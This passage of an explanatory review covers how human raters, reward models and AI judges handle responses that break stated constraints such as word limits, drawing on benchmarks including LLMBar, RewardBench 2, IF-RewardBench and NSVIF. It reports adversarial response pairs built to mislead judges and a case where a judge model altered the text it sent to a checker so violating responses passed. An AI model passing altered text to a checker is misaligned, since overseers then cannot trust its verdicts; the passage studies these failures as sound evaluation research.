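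Its overall quality score was 3.68, exactly halfway between the other two. That score was probably calculated from them rather than chosen by the linguists, because its reported margin, 0.30, is also exactly halfway between the other two margins, 0.32 and 0.28. The overall score is therefore poor evidence of how much a broken constraint matters to people, though it would suggest that the linguists gave constraints and helpfulness equal weight if they had chosen it independently.

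*IF-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for testing AI judges, leaves out the pairs of responses that would show how much quality people will give up for compliance. Its annotators check responses against a list of constraints, then verify which of two responses followed them better. They remove pairs in which the less compliant response is better in style, format or writing quality. This makes sense for a benchmark that needs clear right answers.

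The results also depend on how researchers ask for a preference. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people rated responses one at a time and also chose between pairs of the same responses. The two methods gave different results in 58% of 500 comparisons, including cases where one produced a tie and the other a winner. The disagreements mostly involved responses of similar quality. Even so, a penalty that appears in individual ratings, like the one Hosking and colleagues found, may be larger or smaller in the pairwise choices that developers use to train most reward models.

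### How missed violations affect the vote

People could care a great deal about a constraint and still mostly vote for the response that breaks it, if enough of them miss the violation. Suppose that, on the Bradley-Terry reward scale, response A has a quality of 7 and breaks the constraint, while response B has a quality of 5 and obeys it. A rater who notices the violation gives B 3 extra points for complying, so B scores 8 against A's 7. For a rater who doesn't notice, B scores only 5.

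Raters who miss the violation see A ahead by 2 points and choose it with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 88%. Those who notice see A behind by 1 point and choose it with probability $1/(1+e^{1})$, or about 27%. If 30% of raters notice, the share of choices that go to A is

$$0.3 \times 0.27 + 0.7 \times 0.88 \approx 0.70.$$

A wins 70% of the time, although most of the raters who know about the violation choose B. The result depends heavily on how many people notice:

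| Raters who notice the violation | Choices that go to A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
| 30% | 70% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 62% | 50% |
| 100% | 27% |

The 30% and the 3 points are both assumptions. The true rate is probably much higher for a forbidden bulleted list than for a word limit.

A reward model trained on these choices would undervalue compliance. A 70% share for A corresponds to a lead of about 0.83 points. Since A's quality advantage is 2 points, the model would learn a value of only about 1.17 points for compliance, while raters who notice the violation value compliance at 3.

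The same 70% would result if every rater noticed the violation and thought compliance was worth only 1.17 points. From this pair alone, nobody could tell whether raters had missed the violation or largely forgiven it. Pairs with a different quality gap could help distinguish the two. If A and B were equally good apart from the constraint, raters would choose A about 36% of the time if most had missed the violation, but only 24% if all had noticed and mostly forgiven it.

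Another test would be to tell raters about the violation and let them choose again. In the first case, A's share would fall from 70% to 27%, and in the second it would stay at 70%. But Hosking and colleagues found that drawing attention to an error can make people weigh it more heavily, so some of the fall might come from pointing out the violation.

Raters may also be right to forgive a violation. In the model, compliance is worth 3 points, which might suit a user who needs valid JSON for a program. For an explanation of the Moon's phases that runs nine words over the limit, compliance might be worth half a point. Raters who noticed the violation would then choose A about 82% of the time, compared with 88% for those who didn't. Making everyone count the words would hardly change the result, and A's win would reflect what people want.

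Whether half a point is fair depends on why the limit was set. The InstructGPT contractors had to guess the reason, but LMArena voters usually know it because they wrote the prompt. If voters noticed a violation and forgave it, their decision is better evidence of what the user wanted than a contractor's.

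## How does a length limit change which response should win?

Without a length limit, the 59-word explanation of the Moon's phases might be better than the 40-word one because it describes more of the phases. The user's 50-word limit is a reason to choose the shorter one. Length limits are the simplest constraint to study, since anyone can count words. They also work against length bias, the tendency of people, judges and reward models to rate longer responses higher.

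### Why longer responses tend to win

People seem to have a modest tendency to prefer longer responses. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses human preference data in which the chosen responses were slightly longer on average than the rejected ones. Reward models can learn the same tendency. In *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), a reward model trained on human preferences scored 4,000 responses, and the scores rose strongly with length.

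AI judges can be very sensitive to length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) studied a benchmark in which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with baseline responses, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. When they tested GPT-4 Turbo against this baseline, its responses won 22.9% of the time when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed.

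LLM judges' preference for longer responses is partly reasonable, because longer responses usually contain more information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested whether length alone was enough by pasting the same response three times. The tripled responses lost to the originals more often than they won. The judge evidently favored more content, though it could still favor more than people did. When asked to decide whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose a discussion of more than 500 words, while people chose a much shorter answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore defines length bias more narrowly, as differences in reward that length causes when the answers are equally correct.

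### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

Dubois and colleagues tried to estimate how often a model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a regression to the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

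Here $m$ is the model, $b$ the baseline, and $z_m$ and $z_b$ their responses to the prompt $x$. The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-u})$, is the one in the Bradley-Terry formula. The first term measures how good the model is overall. The middle term measures the effect of the length difference, which is first divided by its standard deviation. The last term accounts for differences in prompt difficulty. Because the tanh function flattens out, making a very long response even longer adds little to the middle term.

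To remove the effect of length, the researchers set the middle term, the length term, to zero and recalculate the win rate. Suppose the model and prompt terms add up to −0.5, $\phi$ is 1, and the response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1), or about 0.76. The sum of 0.26 gives the model a 57% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.5 and the chance is 38%.

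The correction worked fairly well. The gap in win rate between GPT-4 Turbo's concise and detailed responses shrank from 41 percentage points to about 10. AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with only 38 models that rise could be partly due to chance (p = 0.07).

But length-controlled AlpacaEval doesn't test whether a model obeys a length limit. The formula compares the response with the baseline and has no term for what the user asked. Suppose the baseline is the 40-word explanation of the Moon's phases and the model writes the 59-word one. The correction would be the same whether the prompt said "at most 50 words", which the model's response breaks, or "at least 55 words", which the baseline breaks. This problem rarely arises in practice, because only three of the benchmark's 805 prompts state a length limit.

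### What happens when the prompt states a limit

In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue that many prompts have no single right length for a response. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on where the user will read the answer. They stated a length limit in the prompt instead of correcting for length afterwards.

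They collected responses to the other 802 AlpacaEval prompts from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large. The shortest of the three responses to each prompt became the baseline, and its word count became the limit. Each model under test then received the prompt with an added instruction to answer in that many words or fewer.

In the preprint *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a program checked each response's length, and any response over the limit lost automatically. A GPT-4 judge compared the others with the baseline. The judge received only the original prompt, without the limit, so that it assessed only response quality.

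The results below are from 2024. The last column is the win rate divided by the share of responses that stayed within the limit, which estimates how often those responses won.

| Model | Over the limit, limit not stated | Over the limit, limit stated | Win rate with limits | Win rate when compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 77.1% | 49.3% | 29.2% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 77.8% | 39.0% | 35.7% | 59% |
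| Claude 3 Opus | 57.8% | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52% |
| Mistral Large | 49.7% | 17.6% | 28.8% | 35% |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.2% | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% |

Length limits cut GPT-4 Turbo's average response from 277 words to 187, but about half of its responses were still too long. Without a limit, Llama-3-70B wrote even longer responses than GPT-4 Turbo, but it usually stayed within the limit when it had one.

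With stated length limits, Llama-3-70B won more often than GPT-4 Turbo. This reversed their order on ordinary AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 46.1% and Llama-3-70B had 33.2%. Length control had widened GPT-4 Turbo's lead, to 55.0% against 34.4%. GPT-4 Turbo still seems to have written the better responses when it complied with the limits, but this comparison is approximate because the two models complied on different prompts.

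This method also changes how length bias operates. The baseline is exactly as long as the limit, so a compliant response can never be longer than it. A model gains nothing by exceeding the limit, but it may still lose by writing much less. If the limit is 150 words and 60 would be enough, a judge that favors detail may still choose the 150-word baseline over a 60-word response.

The automatic loss is severe, since a response one word over the limit does as badly as one 200 words over. Some of the narrowest violations may depend on how the program counts words, since Yuan and colleagues' tool splits "don't" into two words.

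### Relabelling the winner

Yuan and colleagues also used length limits to create training data. Their method, Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning (LIFT, unrelated to the document-drafting benchmark LIFT-Bench), starts with ordinary preference pairs and discards those in which the two responses differ by fewer than ten words. It then makes two new pairs from each remaining one by adding different length limits to the prompt.

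Suppose raters preferred a 200-word response to a 120-word one. The first new pair has a limit ten words above the longer response, or 210 words. Both responses comply, so the 200-word response remains the winner. For the second pair, the program picks a random limit between the two lengths, such as 150 words. The 200-word response is now too long, so the two swap places. If raters had preferred the 120-word response to begin with, it would win under either limit:

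| Raters' choice | Other response | Added limit | Winner after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 120 words | 210 words | 200-word response |
| 200 words | 120 words | 150 words | **120-word response** |
| 120 words | 200 words | 210 words | 120-word response |
| 120 words | 200 words | 150 words | 120-word response |

The researchers then train a model with DPO on both the original and the new pairs. The same two responses can now be ranked in opposite orders, and only the stated limit explains the difference. A model can't fit both pairs by always favouring long responses or always short ones, so it has to use the limit.

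Under the rule, any violation outweighs any difference in quality, so a wrong 120-word answer would beat an excellent 151-word one. Yuan and colleagues reduced this risk by taking each pair from the two responses people had ranked highest for that prompt.

The paper gives the wrong number for how many preferences were reversed in its data. It started with 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and ranked by people. In 223 pairs the lengths were too similar, in 1,083 the preferred response was shorter, and in 1,894 it was longer. Both the preprint and the 2025 version give the number of original winners that became losers as 1,083. It should be 1,894, because a winner can lose its place only if it was the longer response. The total of 5,954 new pairs is correct, since each of the 2,977 remaining pairs produced two. Reversed pairs therefore made up 32% of the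 new data, not the 18% implied by the published figure. People had originally preferred the longer response in 64% of the pairs that differed noticeably in length.

Llama-2-70B exceeded the limit in 65.8% of its responses after ordinary DPO, but in only 7.1% after training that also included the relabelled data. Its win rate with limits rose from 4.6% to 13.6%. A version of DPO that penalises length regardless of the prompt reduced violations only to 45.0%. That model had learned to write less in general, which doesn't help much when the next limit is even shorter. When the limits were cut to a tenth of their original length, the model trained with ordinary DPO broke almost all of them, while the one trained on relabelled data broke fewer than 10%.

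Results on prompts without length limits are more mixed than Yuan and colleagues suggest when they report no loss of quality. For Llama-2-70B-Chat, they cite the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate, which rose from 12.6% to 12.9%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 23.3% to 20.5%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they cite the length-controlled rate, which rose from 26.3% to 26.5%, but the ordinary rate fell from 25.8% to 22.7%.

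### How well newer models follow length limits

Models follow maximum limits much more easily than exact lengths. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models with lengths from 16 to 8,192 words. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o scored 97.0 for "at most" limits but 49.1 for exact lengths. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model at exact lengths, scored 99.5 and 75.4 respectively. These scores give partial credit for near misses, so 97.0 doesn't mean that 97% of responses complied. Many of the maximum limits were also far longer than what the model would have written anyway, whereas Yuan and colleagues chose limits that would force most models to write less.

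Models fail to follow length instructions partly because they misjudge how much they have written. When Zhang and colleagues told models to report their word counts, the reports were often wrong, and one model repeated the number in the instruction. Reasoning models can do better by drafting a response, counting its words and revising it before they answer, but this helped mainly with short texts.

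Exact word counts were still difficult for models in 2026. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on requests for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and they complied 49.5% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.8 complied 82.3% of the time and GPT-5.5, with its reasoning turned off, 62.7%. Six of the models averaged 89.4% when allowed a range of 8 to 12 words, compared with about 47% on exact counts.

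Compliance also depended on how the limit was worded. It fell to an average of 28.9% when the instruction was not to use any number of words other than the target. With another indirect wording and a target of five words, GPT-5.5 answered only "Au" when asked for the chemical symbol for gold.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on longer texts. In this benchmark, models write military planning briefs of up to 3,000 words. The prompt states the limit, and a program cuts off any text beyond it before grading. Many briefs still ran over the limit and lost their endings.

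An AI judge checks each brief against a long list of points that experts thought it should cover, so longer briefs can score higher. The rank correlation between a model's average brief length and its score was 0.26 with the cap and 0.70 without it. GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 0.078 without the cap, on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1, so the cap probably kept useful material out of its briefs.

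MA-Bench is more lenient about violations than Yuan and colleagues are. It cuts off the excess, so a brief that runs 100 words over loses credit only for what was in those words, and it can still beat a brief that complied. This removes the advantage of writing too much but adds no penalty for ignoring the limit. Truncation suits a reader who can stop at 3,000 words, but it would suit the Moon prompt less well, since the 59-word explanation would end in the middle of its last sentence.

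## How often do AI judges prefer the response that breaks the constraint?

AI judges prefer the response that breaks a constraint in a substantial minority of cases, and reward models usually do so more often. In one difficult test from 2026, Gemini 3 Flash misranked about a quarter of response pairs, while the best dedicated reward model misranked more than 40%. Like human raters, a judge may miss the violation, or detect it but give more weight to something else.

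### Responses designed to mislead judges

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced an early test of this, LLMBar, in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. It contains 419 pairs of responses, and in each pair only one response follows the instruction. The researchers took 100 pairs from existing preference datasets and edited them until one response was objectively better. They built the other 319 so that the worse response would look better.

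Their most common method started with two similar instructions. A weak model answered the real one, and the rival response was a better-written answer to the other. If the real instruction was to explain the Moon's phases, for example, the rival might be a polished explanation of lunar eclipses. The researchers then showed each pair of responses to four ChatGPT-based judges, in both orders, and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were correct.

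The 2023 results on these 319 adversarial pairs were as follows, where guessing would score 50%:

| Judge or reward model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Human experts (agreement on a sample of 60 pairs) | 95% |
| GPT-4 with the best prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-4 with a plain prompt | 73.1% |
| Reward model trained on human preferences | 38.0% |
| Reward model trained on AI preferences | 31.1% |

The reward model trained on human preferences chose the worse response in 62% of the misleading pairs, compared with 30% of the 100 ordinary pairs. These figures don't estimate how often judges err in everyday use, because the researchers selected pairs that were difficult for ChatGPT.

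LLMBar also tests more than constraint following, since the worse response often answers the wrong request. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) object that the preferred response in a pair may still break constraints, while the rejected one may satisfy them all.

Newer judges do much better on the adversarial pairs. *IF-RewardBench* reports scores of 88.7% for Gemini 3 Flash and 88.1% for both DeepSeek-V3.2 and Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with only 8 billion parameters.

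Some small judges still score close to chance. In *VERA*, Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on judging data and human votes, and these judges scored between 55% and 60%. A new training method raised the scores to 65% for the smaller model and 70% for the larger one. How researchers use a judge can matter as much as which judge they choose. The ordinary Qwen3-8B scored 78.7% in the *IF-RewardBench* tests, where the prompt told judges to prioritize instruction following and the model probably reasoned before it answered, whereas the fine-tuned judges in *VERA* gave a verdict immediately.

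### One compliant response among four

The instruction-following part of RewardBench 2 tests constraints more directly. Malik and colleagues used 160 prompts, each a user's request with an added constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u". Each prompt has one response that follows the constraint and three that violate it. A judge or reward model is correct only if it ranks the compliant response highest, so guessing would score 25%.

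These results are from 2025. The average covers all six parts of RewardBench 2, which also test skills such as mathematics and factual accuracy.

| Model | Type | Average | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 84.1 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5 | 61.9 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 76.7 | 37.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model | 76.5 | 41.9 |
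| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 76.5 | 41.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 75.8 | 40.3 |

The top reward model ranked a violating response first in about a third of cases. Of the 15 models with average scores above 75, six scored between 37 and 42 on precise instructions, so they ranked a violating response first about 60% of the time. A developer who chose a reward model by its average score could easily get one that is poor at detecting violations of precise instructions.

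But 60% doesn't mean that these models usually prefer a violation in a straight choice between two responses. With four responses, any of the three violating ones can win. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough conversion if the three are equally attractive. Let $w$ be the odds that the compliant response beats any one of them. Its chance of beating all three is then $w/(w+3)$, and for a score of 41.9%,

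$$\frac{w}{w+3} = 0.419, \quad\text{so}\quad w \approx 2.16 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{w}{w+1} \approx 0.68.$$

A model with that score would therefore choose the violating response in about 32% of two-way comparisons, and the top reward model would do so in about 14%.

Larger reward models don't seem to be better at judging whether responses follow precise instructions. Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, and the average score rose from 72.8 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 76.1 with a 70-billion-parameter one. The score on precise instructions fell from 44.4 to 41.9, a difference of only four prompts. That score stayed between 31.9 and 45.0 across all the combinations of base model and training data they list.

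More recent judges do better here too. Gemini 3 Flash chose the compliant response 79.4% of the time in the *IF-RewardBench* tests, but it still preferred the response that broke the constraint in about one case in five.

### Ranking responses by the constraints they meet

*IF-RewardBench* is harder, partly because its instructions contain 5.4 constraints on average, many of which a simple program can't check. It has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models. The researchers used the checkers that came with some instructions. For the rest, two people independently judged whether each response met each constraint, and an inspector resolved disagreements.

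One response counts as better than another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. The 40-word explanation of the Moon's phases would beat the 59-word one, because both avoid bullet points and only the first obeys the word limit. Neither the 59-word explanation nor the 14-word bulleted answer would count as better than the other, since each breaks a constraint the other meets.

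The benchmark scores judges with a Kendall correlation, which compares the judge's ranking with the correct one. Take three responses, where A is better than B and B is better than C. A judge that ranks them A, C, B gets two of the three pairs right and one wrong:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{correct pairs} - \text{wrong pairs}}{\text{all pairs}} = \frac{2-1}{3} \approx 0.33$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, guessing scores about 0, and a completely reversed ranking scores −1. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the wrong order is $(1-\tau)/2$. The researchers used a version of $\tau$ that adjusts for ties, so this conversion is approximate.

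Judges evaluated responses in two ways. With a checklist, they marked each constraint as met or broken, and the researchers ranked the responses by the share of constraints met. In overall comparisons, they chose between two whole responses at a time without a checklist. Reward models could only give overall scores.

| Judge or reward model | With a checklist | Overall | Pairs in the wrong order, overall |
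|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.755 | not tested | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | not reported | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 | about 24% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.519 | 0.456 | about 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 | about 36% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 | about 37% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | not possible | 0.133 | about 43% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.238 | 0.054 | about 47% |

Skywork-Reward-V2, the best dedicated reward model here, also had the highest average on RewardBench 2. In two-way choices, it preferred the wrong response about 12% of the time on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, perhaps 14% on RewardBench 2 by the conversion above, and 43% here. So no single figure can describe how often a judge or reward model prefers a violation. The 43% is the most relevant figure for predicting how a reward model will handle prompts with five constraints of different kinds.

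The humans in the table had not helped create the labels. They scored 0.755, so careful annotators also disagree with the final labels, and this score isn't an upper limit for judges. The judges are older than models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which may do better. But responses from stronger models were harder for judges to rank, probably because those responses were better and more alike. Improvements in the models under test could therefore offset some of the improvement in judges.

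### Violations that judges miss

Even with a checklist, judges make mistakes about individual constraints. *IF-RewardBench* measures these mistakes with F1 scores. For broken constraints, the score combines the share of the judge's "broken" verdicts that were correct with the share of broken constraints that the judge caught. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.909 on satisfied constraints and 0.681 on broken ones. *IF-RewardBench* interprets low scores on broken constraints as evidence that judges are poor at detecting errors.

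Much of that gap is a matter of arithmetic, however, because only about a quarter of the constraints were broken. Consider a judge that checks 100 constraints, of which 25 are broken. It catches 15 of the broken ones, misses the other 10, and wrongly fails 5 satisfied ones. The F1 score is twice the number of correct verdicts of one kind, divided by that same number plus all the mistakes:

$$F_1(\text{satisfied}) = \frac{2 \times 70}{2 \times 70 + 15} \approx 0.90, \qquad F_1(\text{broken}) = \frac{2 \times 15}{2 \times 15 + 15} \approx 0.67$$

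Both scores come from the same 15 mistakes and are close to Gemini 3 Pro's. It is more informative to compare Gemini 3 Pro with humans, who scored 0.923 on satisfied constraints and 0.744 on broken ones. Gemini 3 Pro was somewhat worse at both.

Weaker judges clearly tend to pass constraints that the response broke. A judge that passed every constraint would score about 0.85 on satisfied constraints and zero on broken ones. Qwen3-8B did only slightly better, scoring 0.848 and 0.282.

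A judge can also have high overall accuracy while missing most failures to meet a constraint. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had people label 653 constraints and found that responses satisfied 555, partly satisfied 33 and broke 65. A judge that always answered "yes" would be right in 85% of cases, and one that recognised only a third of the 98 partial or complete failures could reach 90%. The researchers tested judges including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and concluded that strong overall results didn't guarantee that a judge would reliably detect these rarer cases.

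Some violations are easy to miss without careful checking. One benchmark instruction asks for two sentences without the letter "e". The response includes "A fox hops near a lone tree", which reads well but breaks the rule in three of its seven words. Word limits cause similar trouble. Su and colleagues observed that GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts instead of counting. With an ordinary judging prompt, it passed 347 of 429 responses that broke at least one constraint.

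Long responses probably make broken constraints harder to detect too. Goldstein and colleagues designed LIFT-Bench so that most constraints need checking against only one section, which they consider more feasible than checking them all against the whole document. Their judge, Gemma 4 31B, had an F1 score of 0.73 against human labels.

Judges have particular difficulty when instructions conflict. A developer can give a model standing instructions in a system prompt, and these normally take priority over the user's requests. Part of *IF-RewardBench* tests cases where the two conflict. When comparing responses overall, 14 of the 16 judges and reward models did worse than guessing because they tended to prefer the response that obeyed the user. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored −0.474, meaning it got about 74% of these pairs wrong. The judges may have detected both instructions but misjudged which takes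 priority.

### Violations that judges outweigh

A judge can also recognise a fault in a response and still prefer it. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied how four judges weigh different qualities when comparing models' responses with a baseline on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark. They asked each judge for an overall preference and separate preferences on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. They didn't tell the judges how much weight to give each quality.

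They then calculated how closely models' scores on each quality matched their overall scores, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Quality | Average correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The judges gave all these preferences themselves, so a judge that liked a response overall may have given it a good style score as well. The 0.999 therefore doesn't show that style alone determines the verdict. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that judges often confuse separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance, and apply their own interpretations instead of the definitions in the prompt.

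A second experiment is more convincing because Feuer and colleagues changed the responses themselves. They altered all of one model's responses in the same way and had a judge score them again. Making the tone sarcastic cut the model's score by 96%, and compressing the text as much as possible cut it by 63%. Changing an important fact so that the response was wrong cut it by only 13%, though the judge may not have noticed every error.

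The 63% penalty for compression matters most for word limits. A judge that penalizes short text that heavily may well prefer a 59-word explanation to a 40-word one, even when the limit is 50. But constraint following wasn't one of the five qualities, and the researchers didn't test whether the penalty shrinks when the user asks for brevity. Their judges were also from 2024 or earlier.

Results on LLMBar are some evidence that a judge's priorities affect how well it assesses instruction following. Zeng and colleagues added general rules to GPT-4's prompt, including one to put the most weight on whether the response honestly carries out the instruction. Its accuracy on the adversarial pairs rose from 73.1% to 80.8%. The rules didn't indicate which response was correct, so GPT-4 could probably already recognise some of the bad responses but preferred them anyway. The rules may also have made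 it check more carefully.

Asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning before answering, with the same rules in place, reduced its accuracy to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues found that, in its explanations, GPT-4 often favoured the response with better surface quality. More reasoning can make a judge less accurate if it already gives too much weight to the wrong qualities.

### Separating the two causes

Comparing checklist scores with overall scores helps show whether a judge missed a violation or detected it but gave more weight to other qualities. With a checklist, good style can't compensate for a broken constraint, because the judge marks each constraint separately and the ranking depends only on those marks. If judges mostly detected violations but let other qualities outweigh them, a checklist should bring them close to human performance.

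In the *IF-RewardBench* results, a checklist raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 0.059 but left it 0.183 below the human score. For GLM-4.6, the gain was 0.152 and the remaining gap was 0.333. Most of these judges' shortfall therefore seems to come from mistakes about individual constraints. Weighting may account for even less of it than the gains suggest, because a checklist also helps a judge find constraints buried in a long instruction. *IF-RewardBench* gives this as the likely reason for the improvement.

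However, the benchmark gave judges little opportunity to let other qualities outweigh a violation. The prompt for overall comparisons told them to prioritize instruction following and ignore length unless it affected compliance. The responses in each pair were also similar in style and quality. How judges weigh violations against other qualities probably matters more with general judging prompts like those from Zheng and colleagues.

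The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning mainly helps a judge count words and check details. With reasoning turned off, GLM-4.6's checklist score fell by 33%, from 0.422 to 0.284, while its overall score fell by only 6%, which fits that idea. Qwen3-32B showed the opposite pattern, with falls of 11% on checklists and 18% overall.

Repeated votes help a little. When the researchers ran GLM-4.6 five times and used the majority verdict, its checklist score rose from 0.422 to 0.484. Seven votes gave the same score, and nine gave a slightly lower one. Voting works when a judge is usually right. If the votes are independent, a majority of five raises a judge's accuracy on a constraint from 60% to 68%, but lowers it from 40% to 32%. The levelling off suggests that many of the remaining errors are consistent. Voting doesn't show what causes them, which could be that the judge can't count or that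 it always puts style first.

Checklists also aren't always better in practice. Judges picked the best of eight responses to each of 300 new instructions. GPT-5 mini's picks met 83.8% of the constraints when it used a checklist and 85.7% when it compared whole responses in pairs. One likely reason is that a checklist often leaves several responses tied for first. But comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons per instruction, while a checklist takes eight assessments.

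### The conflicts that the benchmarks leave out

RewardBench 2 and IF-RewardBench both avoid cases in which following a constraint makes the answer worse. Both take all the responses to a prompt from the same model, which keeps their general quality similar. Malik and colleagues also removed constraints that damaged responses the most, such as requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. They explain that it isn't clear in advance whether a poor response that satisfies a constraint is better than a good one that doesn't.

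The annotators for *IF-RewardBench* removed pairs in which the less compliant response was better written, and pairs in which both responses broke a constraint but one broke it less badly. They kept 71.2% of the candidate pairs.

As a result, neither benchmark tests the choice between the 59-word explanation of the Moon's phases and the circular answer. Their error rates apply to pairs in which compliance lowers quality little or not at all, so preferring the violation is hard to defend. Judges would probably choose the violating response more often if the compliant one were much worse, but many users would agree with them, so those choices couldn't all count as errors. LLMBar includes responses that look better than they are, but those responses don't do what the user asked. None of the three benchmarks measures how much real quality a judge will give up for compliance.

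### Using judges as constraint checkers

Judges can be very accurate when they check one clear constraint at a time. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) ran a test to choose such a judge for *SEQUOR*, a benchmark of 50-turn conversations with constraints taken from real chats. They paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash write two answers for each pair, one meant to satisfy the constraint and one meant to break it. Four other models then judged the answers.

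| Judge | Correct on violations | Correct on compliant answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 98.1% | 84.9% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 98.4% | 87.9% | 93.2% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 98.8% | 88.3% | 93.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 98.6% | 91.1% | 94.9% |

These judges missed fewer than 2% of violations and seem far better at detection than those in IF-RewardBench, but the violations they checked were deliberate. A model told to break a word limit can exceed it by a wide margin, which is much easier to catch than a response that runs nine words over by accident. Canaverde and colleagues had also removed constraints that judges often disagreed on, and three of the four judges in the table had helped with that filtering. The high scores show that judges can reliably catch obvious violations of clear constraints, but they are weak evidence of how well judges catch subtle ones.

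The lower scores on compliant answers may be partly due to mislabeling, since the researchers inspected only some of the answers by hand and a few of those meant to comply may have failed. If the judges were wrong, though, their errors would compound across constraints. Canaverde and colleagues chose GPT-oss-120B because it was nearly as accurate as GLM-4.7 and more efficient. At 88.3% accuracy per constraint, and if its errors were independent, it would pass a response that met three constraints only $0.883^3$, or about 69%, of the time.

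### Combining judges with code and a solver

Judges that count poorly can write programs to count for them. NSVIF, a system built by Su and colleagues, does this. A language model first splits an instruction into constraints and writes a logical formula that connects them. For each constraint that code can test, such as a word limit, it writes a Python checker. A language model judges constraints such as tone. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, then combines the results.

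The formula is useful when constraints depend on each other. Imagine that the Moon prompt asked for at most 50 words and either no bullet points or exactly three. With $A$ for the word limit, $B$ for no bullets and $C$ for three bullets, the instruction becomes

$$A \land (B \lor C),$$

which means that $A$ must be true along with at least one of $B$ and $C$. The 40-word explanation satisfies the formula. The 59-word one fails it because $A$ is false, and the system can report which constraint was responsible.

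Su and colleagues tested NSVIF on 820 responses, of which 391 followed their instructions and 429 didn't. All the methods below used GPT-4.1:

| Method | F1 score | Violating responses passed | Compliant responses failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 69.1% | 347 | 2 |
| Judge with an optimised prompt | 67.1% | 41 | 173 |
| Separate verdicts combined by the solver, without code checkers | 84.0% | 81 | 49 |
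| Full system | 94.8% | 23 | 18 |

After prompt optimisation, the judge missed far fewer violations but rejected many more good responses, so its F1 score did not improve. Splitting up the instruction and using the solver helped a lot, and adding code checkers removed most of the remaining errors.

However, the test suits this approach. The researchers created the benchmark themselves, and code can check eight of its ten constraint types. They chose the other two, topic and tone, because these are among the least subjective. The advantage would probably be smaller on instructions that mostly concern style or audience.

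The system also needs a capable model. With GPT-4o mini, its F1 score was 37.3%, compared with 66.6% for the same model as an ordinary judge. GPT-4o mini misclassified at least one constraint in 508 of the 820 instructions. It often tried to check a text's topic with code, for example by searching for the word "education" in a text meant to be about education.

Even GPT-4.1 introduced a new kind of error. In all 23 cases where the full system accepted a response that violated the constraints, the model had altered the text while sending it to the checker, and the altered version satisfied the constraints. Sending the original text directly to the checker would avoid this.

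## When is a response that obeys every constraint rated poorly?

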